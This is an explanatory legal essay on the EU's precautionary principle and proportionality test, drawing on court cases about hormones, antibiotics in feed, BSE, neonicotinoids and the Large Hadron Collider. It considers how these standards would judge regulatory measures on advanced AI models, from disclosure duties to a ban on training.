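# Proportionality under the precautionary principle, and how it would judge measures on AI

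## What the precautionary and proportionality principles require

The precautionary principle is a rule of European Union law that lets public authorities act against a serious risk while scientists are still uncertain whether it is real or how large it is. Regulators have used it mostly for food, chemicals and animal disease, where proof of harm can arrive years after the exposure. Proportionality is a separate and more general requirement of EU law. It requires a public authority's measures to contribute to their aim, go no further than the aim demands, and avoid burdens that outweigh the benefit. An authority may rely on precaution to explain why it acted before the science had settled, but it must still show that the measure it took was proportionate.

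Governments now face this problem with artificial intelligence. Some people who build the most capable AI models warn that later versions could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can yet measure how likely that is. Proposed measures range from a duty to hand over information to a ban on training new models.

### Origins

The precautionary principle grew out of environmental law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, traces its history in the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), according to which the UN General Assembly first recognised it in 1982, in the World Charter for Nature. Ten years later, governments agreed the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under its Principle 15, states apply a "precautionary approach" according to their capabilities. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they may not cite a lack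 of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Principle 15 leaves open which cost-effective measure a state should choose.

The EU's member states wrote the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. What is now Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases the Union's environmental policy partly on precaution. Article 191(3) adds that the Union must take account of the available scientific data and of the benefits and costs of acting or not acting. The treaty does not define the principle, and the Commission accepted that decision-makers, and ultimately the courts, would have to do so.

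The European Commission adopted its communication on the precautionary principle on 2 February 2000. National ministers had asked for clear guidelines the year before, and the Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as a cover for protectionism. The communication is guidance and changes no treaty or statute. Its main ideas gained legal weight in 2002, when EU judges addressed much the same questions in their judgments on a ban on antibiotics in animal feed.

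### Whether to act, and how

The Commission treated whether to act and what action to take as separate decisions.

An authority may consider acting once it has identified a potentially harmful effect and scientists have evaluated it as completely as the data allow but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The authority then has to decide whether the risk might be higher than its society accepts, a judgement the European Commission called "eminently political". A lack of proof of cause and effect, or of an estimate of probability, does not justify inaction, and a minority scientific view deserves attention if the scientists who hold it are credible. The authority's response may still be to do nothing, to fund research, or only to warn the public.

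If it does choose a measure, the Commission expects the following:

- The measure is proportional to the chosen level of protection, meaning the amount of risk that the authority has decided society should not have to bear.
- It does not discriminate. Comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- It is consistent with earlier measures, and similar in scope and nature to those in equivalent areas where the data are complete.
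- The authority has examined the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, including non-economic ones.
- The authority reviews the measure as new scientific data come in.
- The measure can make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. Makers of medicines and pesticides already carry this burden, since they must do the scientific work before they may sell. The Commission refused to turn that into a general rule.

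Under the criterion of review, the Commission regards precautionary measures as provisional, but it ties their duration more to the state of scientific knowledge than to a fixed time limit. A measure may stay in place as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to accept, but research must continue in the meantime.

The Commission said that a total ban may be a disproportionate response to a potential risk in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others. It gave no formula for telling these cases apart. Authorities must not aim at zero risk, so a ban is not justified merely because no other measure would reduce the risk as much. They should consider milder options that reach an equivalent level of protection, such as tighter controls, reduced exposure or provisional limits. But an incomplete risk assessment may leave them with few options, because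 it is hard to set a safe limit for a danger that nobody can yet describe well. A ban therefore has to pass the same test as any other measure, and whether it passes depends largely on whether something milder would protect people as well.

### Proportionality in three steps

Two provisions in the EU's basic texts require proportionality. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the content and form of any EU action may not go further than the objectives of the treaties require. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) applies when a measure limits a protected right. The limit must be set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary, and genuinely serve a general interest or the rights of others. Serious measures on AI would usually have to meet these conditions, since the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a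 business and the freedom of research.

Lawyers commonly break the requirement into three steps:

1. Suitability: the measure contributes to its aim in a consistent way.
2. Necessity: no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. The last two words matter, because a gentler measure that does half the job is no objection.
3. Balancing: the burden is not excessive compared with the benefit.

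The Commission's criteria are similar. It wants authorities to use measures that can achieve the chosen level of protection, look for less restrictive alternatives with an equivalent effect, and compare acting with not acting to confirm that the measure has an overall advantage.

The classic statement of the test is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), which lawyers call Fedesa after the animal-health federation that brought the case. The Council, which represents the EU's member states, had banned certain hormones in livestock farming. Fedesa and several drug companies challenged the ban on each step of the test. They argued that it was unsuitable, because inspectors could not enforce it and a dangerous black market would follow; unnecessary, because information and advice would calm consumers just as well; and excessive,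 because of the money traders would lose.

The Court rejected all three arguments. Inspectors had other methods of control, and it was not obvious that allowing only the "natural" hormones would prevent a black market. On necessity, the judges found that the companies had mistaken the Council's aim, which was to remove trade barriers and distortions of competition between countries with different hormone rules, with due regard to health. The Council could reasonably conclude that labels on meat would not do that. The judges also held that the importance of the objectives justified even substantial financial harm to certain traders.

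Whether a measure is necessary depends heavily on how the authority describes its aim. If a government wants to keep dangerous AI models off its market, taking a model off sale may be enough. But if it wants to prevent anyone from creating a model that could escape human control, acting after training may be too late, which would leave far fewer adequate alternatives.

EU legislators have applied the Charter's conditions to a ban on certain AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The legislators accepted that this interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and defended it as closely tailored. The rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and a company whose system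 serves another purpose need only take reasonable and adequate safeguards. The legislators did not need to rely on precaution, because they treated the harm as present and serious. A limit on training a model because of what it might later do would have to meet the same conditions with weaker evidence.

### How closely a court looks

In Fedesa, the Court of Justice of the European Union also held that it would strike down a measure on agricultural policy only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. It reasoned that the treaty gave the legislature political responsibility for that policy, and therefore discretion. The companies claimed to have scientific evidence that the five hormones were safe, but the Court declined to order an inquiry into it. National authorities had reached different conclusions about the dangers, and the Court considered this enough to keep a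 ban within the Council's discretion.

This leaves authorities a lot of room. A judge who would have preferred labels to a ban can intervene only if the legislature's choice was plainly wrong. EU courts have also been reluctant to intervene when claimants argued that the institutions had protected people too little.

In Fedesa, the Court tied the legislature's discretion to the treaty articles on agriculture, whereas the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the power to harmonise the internal market. A company could therefore argue that the AI Act deserves closer scrutiny. That argument looks weak, because the European Commission read the case law as granting the same latitude to any EU institution with broad discretionary powers, and a legislature deciding how much AI risk to accept is making a similar political choice. Fedesa's "manifestly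 inappropriate" test is also a standard for judges reviewing somebody else's decision. The legislature itself must still choose a measure that is suitable, necessary and not excessive, and a court can uphold a measure that is not a good one.

### Does precaution reach AI?

The communication covers risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. It does not mention software, and parts of it fit software badly. In its annex on risk assessment, the Commission described looking for hazardous "biological, chemical or physical agents" and then trying to relate the dose to the size of the effect, but an AI model has no dose.

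The Commission's test for invoking the principle turns on the potential harm, which can come from any "phenomenon, product or process". If an AI model helped someone make a pathogen, the threat to human health would be of the same kind as that from an infected carcass. The principle has also been applied beyond environmental policy before. When the Court of Justice upheld the export ban on British beef in 1998, during the mad cow disease crisis, the treaty named precaution only in its environmental title. The Court still allowed protective measures against an uncertain risk to human health, and drew on the environmental provisions to support its reasoning. EU institutions now treat this wider scope as ordinary, and EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, extends it to consumer policy and food law.

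The AI Act's wording links it to the precautionary principle, although Article 1 does not name precaution. The Act's purpose, stated on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, includes a "high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, with democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among them. The treaty uses the same phrase for the environment and public health. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, reproduces on its website, also covers reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety and public security.

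The explicit reference to the precautionary principle comes in a voluntary document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is for the companies behind the most advanced models. In the recitals, signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment of a systemic risk. They also accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks. Another recital commits them to proportionality, but only in the sense that scrutiny and paperwork should grow with the risk, which is narrower than the three-step test. The first draft came closer to that test, with tests of suitability and necessity, according to the Digi-Con blog post *European Artificial Intelligence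 Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*.

The Code does not bind anyone who has not signed it. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes it as voluntary, though the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. A court could treat the recital as a sign of how the field understands its duties, but hardly as a source of law.

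The precautionary principle, as the Commission framed it, probably covers AI where the feared harm is death or injury on a large scale. Invoking it for harm only to democracy or to rights such as privacy probably extends the principle, and the texts give that extension some support without settling it. The difference matters most for drastic measures. A legislature can justify a modest duty on internal-market grounds alone, but it could hardly defend a halt to training without relying on a harm that has not happened yet.

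### Six measures on AI

The measures below concern general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models able to perform a wide range of tasks, and run roughly from the lightest burden to the heaviest. Several depend on what counts as a "large" training run, which regulators gauge by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that this threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. A legislator who attached a licence or a ban to it would need to reconsider it.

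1. A disclosure duty obliges developers to document their models and give the information to authorities or the public. The AI Act already contains such duties, and the Code offers a standard form for meeting them.
2. Mandatory evaluations and safeguards go further. Developers must test a model for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. Under the Code, signatories identify and analyse the systemic risks, decide whether these are acceptable, and if not add safeguards and assess again, all before the model reaches the market.
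3. Restriction or withdrawal takes an existing model wholly or partly off the market. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request this of a provider "where necessary and appropriate".
4. A licence requirement moves the control to a point before the model exists. The developer may not start a large training run until an authority approves it, and has to produce the evidence that the run is safe enough. EU law has no such licence for AI, but it has long required prior approval for medicines, pesticides and food additives.
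5. A one-year pause stops all large training runs for twelve months, whatever safety evidence an individual developer can offer. Existing models stay in use. Because the Commission ties precautionary measures to the progress of knowledge, a pause of this kind would need a research programme to go with it.
6. An indefinite ban forbids large training runs with no end date. To satisfy the Commission's criterion of review, the authority would still have to re-examine the ban as evidence accumulated, and lift or loosen it once the risk no longer exceeded the level society had chosen to accept.

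## How the EU court tested a ban on antibiotics in animal feed

On 17 December 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics as additives in animal feed. Nobody had proved that this use harmed people, and the Council relied on the precautionary principle. Two manufacturers, Alpharma and Pfizer Animal Health, sued to have the ban annulled, and both lost on 11 September 2002. *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) is the more useful of the two judgments as a model, because the evidence against Alpharma's product was thinner. The Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's two courts and now called the General Court, asked first whether the Council had enough evidence to act at all, and then whether the ban was proportionate.

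### What the Council knew

Farmers had long mixed small doses of antibiotics into the feed of poultry, pigs and calves, because the animals then gained weight faster and needed less feed before slaughter. Constant low doses also favour bacteria that can survive the drug. This endangers people only if bacteria in the animals become resistant, the resistance reaches humans, and the drug then works less well against some dangerous human infection. Resistant bacteria might survive cooking in contaminated meat and settle in the human gut. Even if they are harmless themselves, they might pass their resistance genes to bacteria that cause disease.

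The EU had to reconsider antibiotics in feed because of Sweden, which had stopped using them in 1986. When Sweden joined the EU, its terms of entry let it keep its own rules only until the end of 1998, and by then the EU had to decide whether to change the common rules as Sweden wanted. In February 1998 Sweden asked it to withdraw all eight antibiotics then authorised for feed. The Council withdrew virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate and left the other four on the market, according to the Court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The Council's policy was to end the feed use of any antibiotic that doctors also prescribed, or that could make bacteria resistant to one they prescribed.

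Alpharma was the only manufacturer of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area. Doctors used the drug mainly on the skin, eyes and similar surfaces, because it can poison the kidneys if it enters the bloodstream. Farmers had used it for more than 40 years. Sweden's own experts had written that the information on it was "too scarce for an assessment of the possible risks". British reviewers found no reported link between its use in animals and resistance in people. Thirteen Dutch scientists were more worried and concluded that its use in feed produced resistance in livestock.

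Bacitracin's sales to hospitals were modest, but the Council wanted to preserve any chance of using it against enterococci that no longer responded to vancomycin, the usual treatment. Enterococci are bacteria that can cause dangerous infections in patients with weak immune systems. A small study in 1995 had raised hopes that bacitracin might work against the resistant strains, though two later studies found little effect. Both sides agreed that nobody had yet established that resistance to bacitracin zinc passed from animals to people.

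### How much evidence was enough

Alpharma argued that the Council had pursued "zero risk" and banned a product on little more than rumour. The Court of First Instance set out how much evidence a precautionary measure needs, and later courts have relied on that standard.

An authority may act on a risk only if the scientific data available at the time adequately support it, even if they do not fully demonstrate it. The authority does not have to wait for conclusive evidence that the risk is real or of how serious the effects would be, or for anyone to fall ill. But it may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The judges excluded conjecture because nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed carries no risk, now or in future, so a rule that accepted conjecture would let an authority ban any additive it liked.

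The authority must also carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, covering the probability and severity of the harm. Nobody had quantified the probability of harm from bacitracin zinc, and the judges did not require it. The Council was entitled to decide how much risk society should tolerate, and the judges would intervene only over a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. They tested the Council's assessment against what it knew, or should have known, in December 1998, so later studies could not invalidate the ban.

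The weakest part of the Council's case was the missing scientific opinion. The EU had a Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition to answer such questions, but it had never assessed bacitracin zinc. The European Commission explained that it had asked, and that the committee had regarded the matter as one for the Scientific Steering Committee, another advisory body. The judges did not accept this, because the institutions could not rely on confusion among their own committees and the Commission could have set a deadline. The Council also pointed to the Standing Committee, where national governments are represented and officials had reviewed the science. The judges treated it as a political body, which did not publish its analysis and could not replace independent advice.

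The judges rejected these excuses but still upheld the Council's assessment. They held that an authority could act without its scientific committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of objectivity, and found that both conditions were met. The Council had reports from the World Health Organization and several national bodies, and the committee's opinions on the other three antibiotics. A peer-reviewed comment, *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court of First Instance*, criticised the Court for applying its own requirements leniently. The criticism has some force, because the Scientific Steering Committee's first conclusions were due in May 1999, and Alpharma could reasonably ask why the Council could not wait five months before banning a drug with a 40-year record. Part of the reason was Sweden's deadline, which the EU had set for itself.

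In Pfizer's case, which concerned virginiamycin, the scientific committee did give an opinion, and it went against the ban. Denmark had already banned the drug. According to Olivier Segnana's (2002) article *The Precautionary Principle* in the *German Law Journal*, the committee concluded in July 1998 that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then sent a new study on live rats, which offered evidence that resistance could transfer. The committee replied that the study contained nothing new.

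The Court let the Council depart from this advice because the committee's role was to advise, while the responsibility for deciding was political. But an institution that rejects a scientific opinion must explain why, and its reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". Segnana thought the Court had struck the right balance, since scientists have no mandate to decide which risks a society should accept. The requirement also helps companies challenge a ban, because it is easier to prove that an authority rejected expert advice without a scientific answer than that it struck the wrong balance.

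### Evidence from related antibiotics

The judges still had to explain how a ban on bacitracin zinc could rest on research into other drugs. By 1998 most scientists agreed that resistance was most likely to develop in people when farmers and doctors used the same drug, or drugs so closely related that resistance to one brought resistance to the other. The World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended ending this double use. The Court of First Instance therefore accepted that the Council could treat all such antibiotics as a risk in principle, and then considered whether bacitracin zinc was an exception.

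Alpharma argued first that many enterococci resist the drug naturally, so feeding it to chickens could hardly make matters worse. The judges replied that this was true only of some bacteria, and apparently not of every strain of those, so sensitive strains could still become resistant. Alpharma also argued that the resistance sat on the bacteria's chromosomes, not on plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria readily exchange. Under questioning, the company accepted that chromosomes are also mobile to some extent, so a transfer was less likely but still possible. The argument also did not address resistant animal bacteria that simply settled in the human gut.

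At the hearing, the Council's experts said that resistance was probably passed on in much the same way for all antibiotics. Alpharma's experts answered that each drug is different and that, strictly speaking, only experiments on bacitracin zinc could give reliable conclusions about it. The judges then asked one of Alpharma's witnesses, Professor Olsvik, to consider the question as a regulator would. He agreed that it was acceptable for an authority without specific data to rely on the experiments with the other antibiotics.

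The judges returned to this evidence when they weighed the ban's disadvantages. The recent experiments did not concern bacitracin zinc and did not prove the link even for the drugs they tested. But they had improved scientists' understanding of how resistance transfers, and the Council could reasonably take them as indications that the same might happen with bacitracin zinc. The Court noted that the Council had stated the link for bacitracin zinc more positively in the regulation than the evidence fully supported, but accepted this because scientific opinion was at least divided.

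The Council grouped the drugs together because they shared a mechanism and a use in human medicine. It did not ban the four antibiotics that did not fit this description, and the judges counted this against the charge that it was seeking zero risk. The ruling therefore does not justify bans based on resemblance alone. A regulator who wanted to limit the training of an AI model would have to reason in a similar way, since there is no data on a model that does not yet exist. The regulator would need to say which earlier models are comparable and why their danger should carry over to the new one.

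### Was the ban proportionate?

In the second half of the case, the Court of First Instance used the three-step test from Fedesa, the 1990 judgment on hormones in livestock. It also followed Fedesa's rule that judges annul a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Alpharma made four arguments against the ban.

Alpharma first argued that the ban would defeat its own purpose. Bacitracin zinc also protected poultry against necrotic enteritis, a disease of the gut. Without it, the company said, more birds would fall ill and vets would treat them with stronger antibiotics such as amoxicillin, which matter far more to human medicine. The evidence came largely from Sweden, where animal health suffered in the first three years after 1986, but then hygiene improved and farmers' total use of antibiotics fell. The judges conceded that the same might not happen in the Netherlands or Denmark,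 where farmers kept animals far more densely.

They still rejected the argument, partly because EU law did not allow feed additives to treat or prevent disease, so Alpharma could not count disease prevention as a benefit of its product. They also relied on the World Health Organization's view that long exposure to small doses may cause more resistance than short treatment at full strength. Some harmful side effects would not make the ban manifestly inappropriate when it did reduce the risk it was aimed at. If farmers had to change their methods to make the ban work well, the legislature could ask them to. This is a generous reading of suitability, because the Council had to show only that it was reasonable to expect the ban to reduce resistance overall.

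Alpharma then argued that the Council had milder options. Most experts blamed resistance in people mainly on the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine, so the company said the EU should first stop pharmacies selling them without a prescription. The judges answered that overuse by patients was a separate, additional risk, and that reducing it would leave the risk from animal feed in place. Better prescribing could therefore add to the ban but not replace it.

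Alpharma also suggested phasing out bacitracin zinc gradually, but the judges said it had not shown how this would achieve the aim. Experts regarded resistance as "virtually irreversible", meaning that once it has spread, it disappears, if at all, only long after farmers stop using the drug. Any resistance that built up during a slow withdrawal might therefore remain. Once the Council had established a risk, the company had to prove that a gentler measure would be as effective, and irreversibility made that much harder. The Council had allowed six months for using up stocks in most member states, which Alpharma took as a sign that the matter was not urgent. The judges did not answer this directly, and counted the six months in the ban's favour.

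Alpharma's third argument was that the ban did more harm than its benefits justified. The company contrasted its case with mad cow disease, where the EU had faced a fatal, incurable illness and new evidence of danger. Here the feared harm was that a drug doctors seldom used would become less effective, and no new evidence on that drug had appeared. The company argued that another six to twelve months on the market would probably have made no decisive difference. It also cited a 1999 report in which a British advisory committee recommended close review of bacitracin zinc but no immediate ban. The report appeared after the Council had acted, and the judges did not discuss it.

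The judges accepted that doctors made limited use of the drug and that scientists had little data on it. They weighed these weaknesses in the Council's case against a worsening situation. Resistance was spreading faster, companies were bringing fewer new antibiotics to market, and any drugs that doctors lost to resistance would probably be lost for good. Antibiotics in feed were also not strictly necessary, since farmers could raise animals without them, at a higher cost to themselves and eventually to shoppers. As in Fedesa, the company's financial losses did not change the outcome. The Court's President had taken the same view on 30 June 1999, when he refused to suspend the ban the day before it took effect in most member states. The Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) announced that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health.

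The court's decision probably depended largely on the product's modest benefits. If the product had been valuable and had no substitute, the judges would have had to say much more about what people would lose under the ban.

Finally, Alpharma complained that nobody had carried out a cost-benefit analysis. The Council accepted that it had to do one, and the Court of First Instance called such an analysis a particular expression of proportionality in cases about managing risk. But the court set a low standard. The Council did not have to produce one document containing a calculation. It was enough that the officials who prepared the decision had reports on the effects of a ban. The Dutch scientists had assessed what a ban would mean, the Swedish report analysed the economic effects of Sweden's own ban, and specialists at a conference in Copenhagen had discussed the consequences at length.

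The judges again looked only for a manifest error when they reviewed the weighing of costs and benefits. Alpharma relied on a Belgian study to argue that farmers would need more feed and that their animals would produce more manure. The judges attributed the pollution to farming practices, which other rules could address. They added that farmers could still use the four antibiotics that remained on the market, and repeated that public health must take precedence over economic considerations. Because of that priority, the cost-benefit plea added little to the plea about excessive disadvantages. Nobody had to quantify the health benefit or show that it exceeded the cost.

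### A provisional ban, and what came after

The regulation required the European Commission to re-examine the ban before 31 December 2000, based on research into resistance and a surveillance programme, carried out with the manufacturers' help, on animals that had received the drugs. The Court of First Instance cited this duty, together with the six-month transition, as a reason why the ban was not manifestly disproportionate. It also described the policy as a provisional withdrawal combined with continued research. A measure adopted on incomplete evidence is easier to defend if the authority has committed to reviewing it, though the court did not say that a ban without a review clause would have been unlawful.

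Alpharma raised a practical difficulty with this kind of review. The company had helped pay for the surveillance programme, and said that taking the drug out of feed would make the results less valid. The judges replied that health came before completing the research, even if the ban distorted the studies. An authority can therefore promise to revisit a ban in light of new data while the ban makes some of that data harder to collect. A pause on training AI models could have the same problem if researchers needed new models to learn how dangerous such models are.

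The judges also did not ask whether the review had taken place. They ruled some 20 months after its deadline, but they were assessing the regulation as it stood in December 1998, when the review was not yet due. A company that thought the review overdue would presumably have needed to bring a separate case.

The EU later made the provisional ban on bacitracin zinc permanent. Regulation (EC) No 1831/2003, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in September 2003, let producers sell antibiotics as feed additives only until 31 December 2005, except for drugs against certain parasites, chiefly in poultry. It also ended growth promotion with the four antibiotics that the Council had left on the market in 1998. The regulation does not prove that the Council had been right about bacitracin zinc, because the legislators were by then removing the whole category. They gave farmers more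 than two years to adapt, the kind of gradual withdrawal that Alpharma had asked for but not received.

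## When courts have found a risk too speculative

The judges in the Alpharma case did not have to define the exact line between uncertainty and conjecture, because they found that the Council had enough evidence. Judges in other cases have treated some feared harms as uncertain risks and others as conjecture. One of those cases was a complaint in Germany that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth.

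### Acting on a possible link

In *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998), British farmers and meat traders challenged the EU's ban on British beef exports before the European Court of Justice. Cattle in the UK had suffered from BSE, or mad cow disease, for years, and Britain and the EU already had controls. On 20 March 1996, the British government's scientific advisers announced that BSE was "the most likely explanation" for a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human disease with no known cure. The European Commission banned the exports a week later.

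The farmers argued that the announcement revealed no new risk, because Britain had banned the most dangerous offal in 1989 and the scientists traced the human cases to exposure before then. The Court disagreed, because the link "had ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis and had become a possibility". It upheld the ban even though the EU's veterinary committee had concluded on 22 March that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans.

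They also considered whether the existing controls worked. Inspectors had begun unannounced visits to slaughterhouses only in May 1995, and found a significant proportion breaking the rules. Britain had no system for tagging cattle and tracking their movements, so nobody could be certain that a calf's mother had been free of the disease. These doubts about the safeguards strengthened the case for a ban. The Commission had also made the ban temporary and accepted that it would have to review the ban after further scientific study.

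The Court took a similar approach in Afton Chemical (2010), which concerned MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese. EU legislators had capped manganese in fuel and required a label, although scientists had not settled how the additive affected health. The manufacturer said the evidence did not support the cap. The judges upheld the cap because the legislators could act on the data they had while the uncertainty lasted.

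### Doubts about an approved product

The European Court of Justice's *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021) concerned two neonicotinoid insecticides that the EU had already approved. Bayer made both, clothianidin and imidacloprid, and farmers used them as seed coatings and in other ways. In March 2012 two studies in *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of neonicotinoids could considerably affect the survival of honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses such risks for the EU, first replied that more research was needed. In January 2013 it identified high acute risks to bees from several uses, including from dust that drifts off treated seeds during sowing, and listed many gaps in the data. The European Commission restricted the products that May.

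Bayer argued that the Commission should need stronger evidence against a product it had already approved, but the judges found no such rule in the pesticide legislation. The Commission had to produce solid and convincing evidence that raised a reasonable doubt about whether the product still met the conditions for approval. The company then had to show that the product did meet them. The Commission did not have to wait for ongoing studies to finish.

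Bayer also complained that the General Court had accepted purely hypothetical risks. The approval rules protected bee colonies, but much of the evidence concerned the deaths of individual bees. The European Court of Justice replied that nobody disputed a connection between individual deaths and danger to the colony. Scientists were uncertain only about how many bees had to die before a colony was at risk.

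The closest call concerned spraying on leaves, which EFSA had not assessed. The Commission could restrict it only if it could reasonably assume that the risks were similar to those of the uses EFSA had assessed. The General Court had considered two ways the insecticide might spread through a sprayed plant. The studies on both sides were too weak to support the assumption for downward movement. But spray also lands on the soil, where roots can absorb it and carry it up through the plant, and the judges accepted this one believable route as enough to uphold the restriction.

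In Fidenato (2017), the Court gave more protection to a product that the EU had already approved. Italy had banned the cultivation of MON 810, a genetically modified maize, and prosecuted farmers who grew it anyway. Italy relied on new Italian studies, but EFSA found nothing in them to justify emergency measures. The EU's law on genetically modified food allowed such measures only where a product was evidently likely to cause a serious risk. The Court held that a member state could not use the precautionary principle to lower that threshold, partly because these products had gone through a full scientific assessment before sale.

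The two rulings are compatible. Italy had used an emergency power with a strict condition, so the Court could rule against it without calling its fears conjecture. The pesticide law contains a similar emergency power, but the Commission had used the ordinary review procedure, which requires less evidence. Bayer complained that this was in effect an emergency measure. The judges answered that the conditions for an ordinary review were met and that EFSA had had more time than the law required. The protection a company gets from an existing approval therefore depends largely on which power the authority uses.

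### Bans without an assessment

In 2001, Norway lost a case over its refusal to allow the sale of cornflakes with added vitamins and iron. It had argued that its population did not need the extra nutrients. The EFTA Court, which applies single-market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, held that a government relying on precaution must first identify how the product might damage health, and then evaluate that risk comprehensively using the latest scientific information. Norway had not done this, and showing that people don't need extra nutrients does not show that the nutrients are dangerous.

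EU judges have ruled the same way on similar bans. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes how the Netherlands prohibited added vitamins and minerals unless the population had a nutritional need for them. In 2004 the Court ruled against the Dutch government and required the same two steps as in the Norwegian case. Denmark had already lost a similar case. Too much of some vitamins can make people ill, but the governments had not shown that the foods they banned posed a real threat to health.

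### The complaint about the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator near Geneva run by CERN, the European physics organisation. CERN planned to raise the energy of its experiments in stages from about 2 trillion to 14 trillion electronvolts. Under one theory of gravity, the collisions might create miniature black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that such a black hole could grow by swallowing the matter around it and, in the worst case, destroy the planet in less than five years. She wanted the courts to make Germany, a member of CERN, press for a limit at the energy older accelerators had already used. After losing in the administrative courts, she took her case to the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court.

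Most physicists who had studied the question thought the disaster impossible. The collider might not produce black holes at all, and according to Stephen Hawking's theory, any it did produce should evaporate at once. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays had always caused the same kind of collision in the atmosphere without doing any damage. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) estimated that nature has caused as many of these collisions on Earth alone as about a million experiments like the collider's would. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), working in CERN's own theory division, had examined black holes and other hypothetical objects and found no risk.

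The complaint relied on the constitutional right to life and physical integrity, which obliges the German state to protect people. The judges said that the greater the possible damage to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. An apocalyptic disaster caused by a scientific project, they said, must be practically ruled out by the standards of current science and technology. If there is a comprehensible way it could happen, and scientists are discussing it or at least cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is taking part in the dangerous activity itself, it must stop.

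She still lost, because she had not shown that a danger existed. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quoted the court as saying she could not give a "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. The judges distinguished reasonable doubts within accepted science from hypothetical chains of events beyond it. They regarded the second kind as a residual risk that everyone in a technological society has to bear, because nobody can exclude future harm with certainty.

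The Bundesverfassungsgericht found that her argument relied partly on a general distrust of the laws of physics, when she should have answered the counterarguments. She had also added ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The court found her reasoning circular, since she inferred that the experiments were dangerous from the disasters she thought they might cause. The judges said that if they accepted a causal story made up for one project, which nobody could test independently, people could stop any research they liked in the same way.

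She had also asked for the energy limit to stay in place until experiments disproved her warning. The judges refused to put this burden on the state. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. Most scientists rejected those assumptions and considered the scenario refuted. The judges held that the government could rely on established knowledge, and they declined to settle the scientific controversy.

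The court held that the complainant had to show an at least hypothetically conceivable connection between the collider experiments and the feared disaster, even if that disaster was the destruction of the Earth. The scale of possible damage obliges the state to act only after someone has given a substantiated warning. The judges contrasted the case with the court's earlier decisions on nuclear power, where everyone agreed that reactors contained deadly radioactivity and disputed only whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the dispute was over whether there was any danger.

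A claimant therefore cannot rely on an enormous harm multiplied by a tiny probability unless she has reason to think the probability is more than a guess. The order is not entirely clear about how good that reason must be, because the judges asked for a "hypothetically conceivable" connection in one passage and dismissed "hypothetical" causal chains in another. The best reading is probably that the claimant's account of the harm may be unproven but must fit established knowledge and be open to independent checking. A claim that AI could cause human extinction would have to meet the same standard.

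The order has limited value as a precedent. The court refused to hear the complaint because it lacked substance, and did not rule fully on its merits. It also decided only whether Germany had to act, whereas the judges in the beef and insecticide cases asked whether an authority had been allowed to act, which is much easier to show. If the German government had been worried enough to press CERN for a lower energy limit, the judges might well have left that choice to it too, since they stressed throughout that assessing such risks was a matter for the executive.

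### What decided the cases

The courts gave a lot of weight to explanations of how the harm could occur. Scientists could describe how BSE might reach people through infected meat, and how insecticide reached bees through dust, pollen and nectar, even though they could not say how much harm would follow. The woman who challenged the collider also offered an explanation, but it conflicted with what most physicists regarded as established.

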